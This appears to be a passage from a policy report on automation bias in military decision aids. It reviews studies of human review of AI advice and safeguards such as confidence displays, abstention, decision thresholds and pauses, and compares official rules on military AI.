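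Making a judgment before seeing an aid's advice can make people more likely to resist the advice without making them better at telling whether it is right. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

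Whether people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's analysis may matter less with a better designed system. In a trial by Everett and colleagues (2025), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent and those who judged first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors with conventional resources scored 75 percent. An intelligence analyst reviewing a cargo manifest has time to judge first, but a Patriot crew with one minute to decide may not.

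Practice on the aid's failures is meant to teach operators from experience that the aid can be wrong. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some students encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could make mistakes. The first group later checked more of the readings needed to verify the aid's advice, though still not all of them.

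When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis in the main experiment, five of the 24 students followed it. Those five had checked less than the others, but five errors are too few to show whether the training prevented any. The experiment is good evidence that practice increases checking, but only weak evidence that it prevents disasters. Practice also takes training time, and people who have watched an algorithm fail may start to reject its good advice. Patriot crews still made errors like those of 2003 after instructors added such incidents to their training.

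Commanders can help reduce errors by holding people accountable for the right thing. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance on a flight task. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of omission and commission. Those accountable for response time or steering did not show the same benefit. Grading air-defence crews mainly on speed may therefore do little to make them check more. Punishing them for fratricide but not for missed missiles may lead them to hold fire too long.

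Reminders are cheaper than training, but their effect is doubtful. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts, after US regulators found that its driver-assistance system did not keep drivers engaged. Kahn and colleagues note in their 2024 study of automation bias that drivers could ignore some of the new safety features and that the update's effect was unclear. The regulators opened another investigation in April 2024.

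### What the aid displays

An aid that shows how confident it is can direct the operator's attention to doubtful cases. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 pilots in a flight simulator, using an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment, and the others knew only its overall reliability. Those who saw the changes stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

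This safeguard depends on the aid being less confident when it is wrong. The language models in the radiology study were barely less confident when they were wrong, so displaying their confidence could reassure people about a wrong answer. The display also gives a hurried crew one more thing to read.

Explanations of an AI's recommendations have a poorer record as a safeguard. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An explanation is more useful if it gives people something they can check quickly. For example, if it includes the date of the satellite image behind a proposed target, people can see when the image is old and ask for a newer one.

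An aid can also abstain in doubtful cases, passing them to people without a recommendation. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) trained a system to decide when a mammography AI should defer to clinicians. On past British screening data, the system would have cut false positives by 25 percent without missing more cancers. Because the test used existing records, it could not show how clinicians would behave if they knew the AI had deferred a case.

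Bondi and colleagues (2022) studied how people identify animals in wildlife photographs when an AI defers to them. People became more accurate when they learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its guess. This suggests that a military aid should label doubtful tracks "unknown" without adding "possibly hostile".

If the aid in the imaginary unit abstained on every unusual track, leaving those to people, and judged every routine one, the unit would make about 20 routine errors and 10 catastrophic ones, compared with 20 and 30 when operators accept every label. But suppose the aid recognises only 80 of the 100 unusual tracks and errs on 30 percent of the other 20. People would make eight catastrophic errors and the aid six. The total of 14 is less than half the number made when operators accept every label, but still more than the 10 that people make unaided. If the aid also abstained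 on 5 percent of routine tracks, operators would have 495 more tracks to judge, and the delay might matter in a large attack.

### A second source, a higher threshold and a pause

Training and better displays can't help much if all the evidence on the screen is wrong, but a separate source of evidence can if it doesn't share the first one's faults. The most striking measured result in air defence is from the 1988 exercise, where restoring IFF sharply reduced how often Patriot batteries fired on friendly fighters. Adding a source requires equipment and time. It also creates a new way to go wrong, because operators may mistake a broken source for a working one that has received no signal, as they did aboard the Gettysburg. In targeting, the public information recently added to Maven is a separate source of this kind.

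Raising the threshold for an irreversible act means requiring more evidence before taking it. This needs no new equipment, but it always increases missed threats as it reduces false alarms. Suppose a computer gives each object a threat score, and the scores of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles form two bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between them, the computer mislabels 6.7 percent of each group. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation cuts false alarms to 0.6 percent but increases missed missiles to 31 percent. If a second sensor moved the curves four standard deviations apart, the same higher threshold would give 0.6 percent false alarms and only 6.7 percent misses. A military that can get better evidence can therefore reduce false alarms without missing more missiles.

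A pause can reduce false alarms because the evidence may change, as it did in the 1995 simulation of a 60-second wait, or because people may use the time to think. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found that people with more time were less likely to stick with an AI's wrong suggestion. Neither benefit is likely if the operator spends the pause looking at a frozen display.

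### Does human review help?

All these safeguards assume that a person who reviews an aid's output can improve it. The main evidence on that assumption is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 studies that Guo and colleagues cite. Across 370 results, teams of people and AI scored on average 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone, but 0.64 above people working without AI.

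The average combines very different results. Teams beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI at the task. For example, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. But when the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence did not significantly change how teams compared with the better of the person or AI alone.

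The likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad. This supports having people review the cases an aid handles poorly, even if the aid is better overall. But the support is indirect, because the meta-analysis compared whole experiments rather than easy and hard cases within each experiment. It also gave no extra weight to rare, catastrophic errors.

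Later trials with language models fit the same pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who couldn't scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92 percent. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial gained more from a system designed for collaboration, and came closer to the 90 percent that the AI scored alone. The design of the collaboration seems to matter a lot, but adding a doctor didn't clearly improve on the AI's score in either trial.

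A military could still want human review that lowers average accuracy if operators may block a shot the aid recommends but may not fire at a track it labels friendly. In the formula for friendly tracks, *f* is then zero, and the team's error rate is *a·g*, which can't exceed the aid's own rate. If operators in the imaginary unit blocked half of the shots recommended because of false "hostile" labels on unusual tracks, catastrophic errors would fall from 30 to 15. But they would also block some shots at real missiles, and could not correct the aid if it labelled an enemy aircraft friendly.

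### When waiting kills

For some weapons, most of these safeguards cause a delay in which a real missile could get through and kill people. Hawley raised this objection to the approval rule imposed on Patriot after Lieutenant White's death.

A pause is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let *q* be the chance that a "hostile" label is right, *c* the share of false labels that a pause exposes, and *d* the share of interceptions that it costs. If *W* is the loss from a wrongful shot and *M* the loss from a missile that gets through, the crew should wait when

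*(1 − q)·c·W > q·d·M*

Suppose a pause before firing exposes half of the false labels but prevents a tenth of the interceptions, and a missile that gets through is ten times as bad as a wrongful shot. Waiting would then do as much good as harm if the label is right one time in three. If the label is right nine times in ten, which is roughly how often the ballistic missile label was right when US Patriots fired in 2003, waiting would do 18 times as much harm as good. If the label is right one time in ten, waiting would do four and a half times as much good as harm.

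The inequality supports different rules for different labels, with no pause for likely ballistic missiles and a required check where labels are often wrong. It also supports safeguards that add no delay at the moment of decision, such as narrower classification criteria, a tested radio link and an up-to-date target list, which all reduce false labels before the crew has to react. Most of the decisions at Minab and aboard the ships that followed the Chinese freighter did not have to be made before an incoming missile arrived, so the objection applies to them only weakly.

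### What official rules require

Official rules recognise the problem unevenly.

| Text | Does it cover advice to commanders? | What it requires on automation bias | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, January 2023 text | Only where the advice is part of a weapon system | Does not use the term, but requires operator training and clear displays | Binds the US military, with waivers |
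| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes | Train personnel to reduce it | Political commitment |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, provisional text of May 2025 | Not as such, since the talks concern weapons | Detect, correct or reduce it as far as possible | Draft |

The American directive is the most detailed about testing. It calls for realistic trials against opponents who adapt, training in a system's limitations, and displays with clear feedback on the system's status. Such feedback might have revealed the faulty IFF aboard the Gettysburg. The directive also calls for officials to set minimum reliability thresholds, but gives no number and does not mention planted errors.

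The directive's exemptions matter more for decision aids. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would probably not have covered the chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese ship. Some operator-supervised defences against sudden or very large attacks also do not need senior review, though they must still be tested. That exemption reflects the need for speed, and the Department of Defense explicitly rejects the idea that safety means never engaging a target. But the same kind of defence caused the Patriot fratricides. The deputy secretary can also waive senior review in cases of urgent military need.

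The text may change soon, if it has not already. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires the update within 90 days, by 3 September, and an annual review. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary on 12 June with concerns about a revision that would speed up fielding and compress testing, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks (Gallego, 2026). But the memorandum could also strengthen testing, since Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that it calls for standard test methods for high-security AI systems.

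The Political Declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, has a broader scope, covering decision support as well as weapons. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that training should enable people to make "context-informed judgments" and reduce automation bias. The UN text goes beyond training and calls for states to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. To show that it had detected automation bias, a state would have to measure how its crews respond to wrong advice, so this wording comes closest to requiring a test with planted errors. Both texts give less attention to operators who reject correct advice. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public but still rejected many corrections, so they could have met a standard for automation bias while failing one for rejecting correct advice.

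The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The repository could supply the unusual cases that testers need, especially if it included occasions when an operator wrongly overruled an aid and nothing happened. The bill was not yet law in late October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in it.
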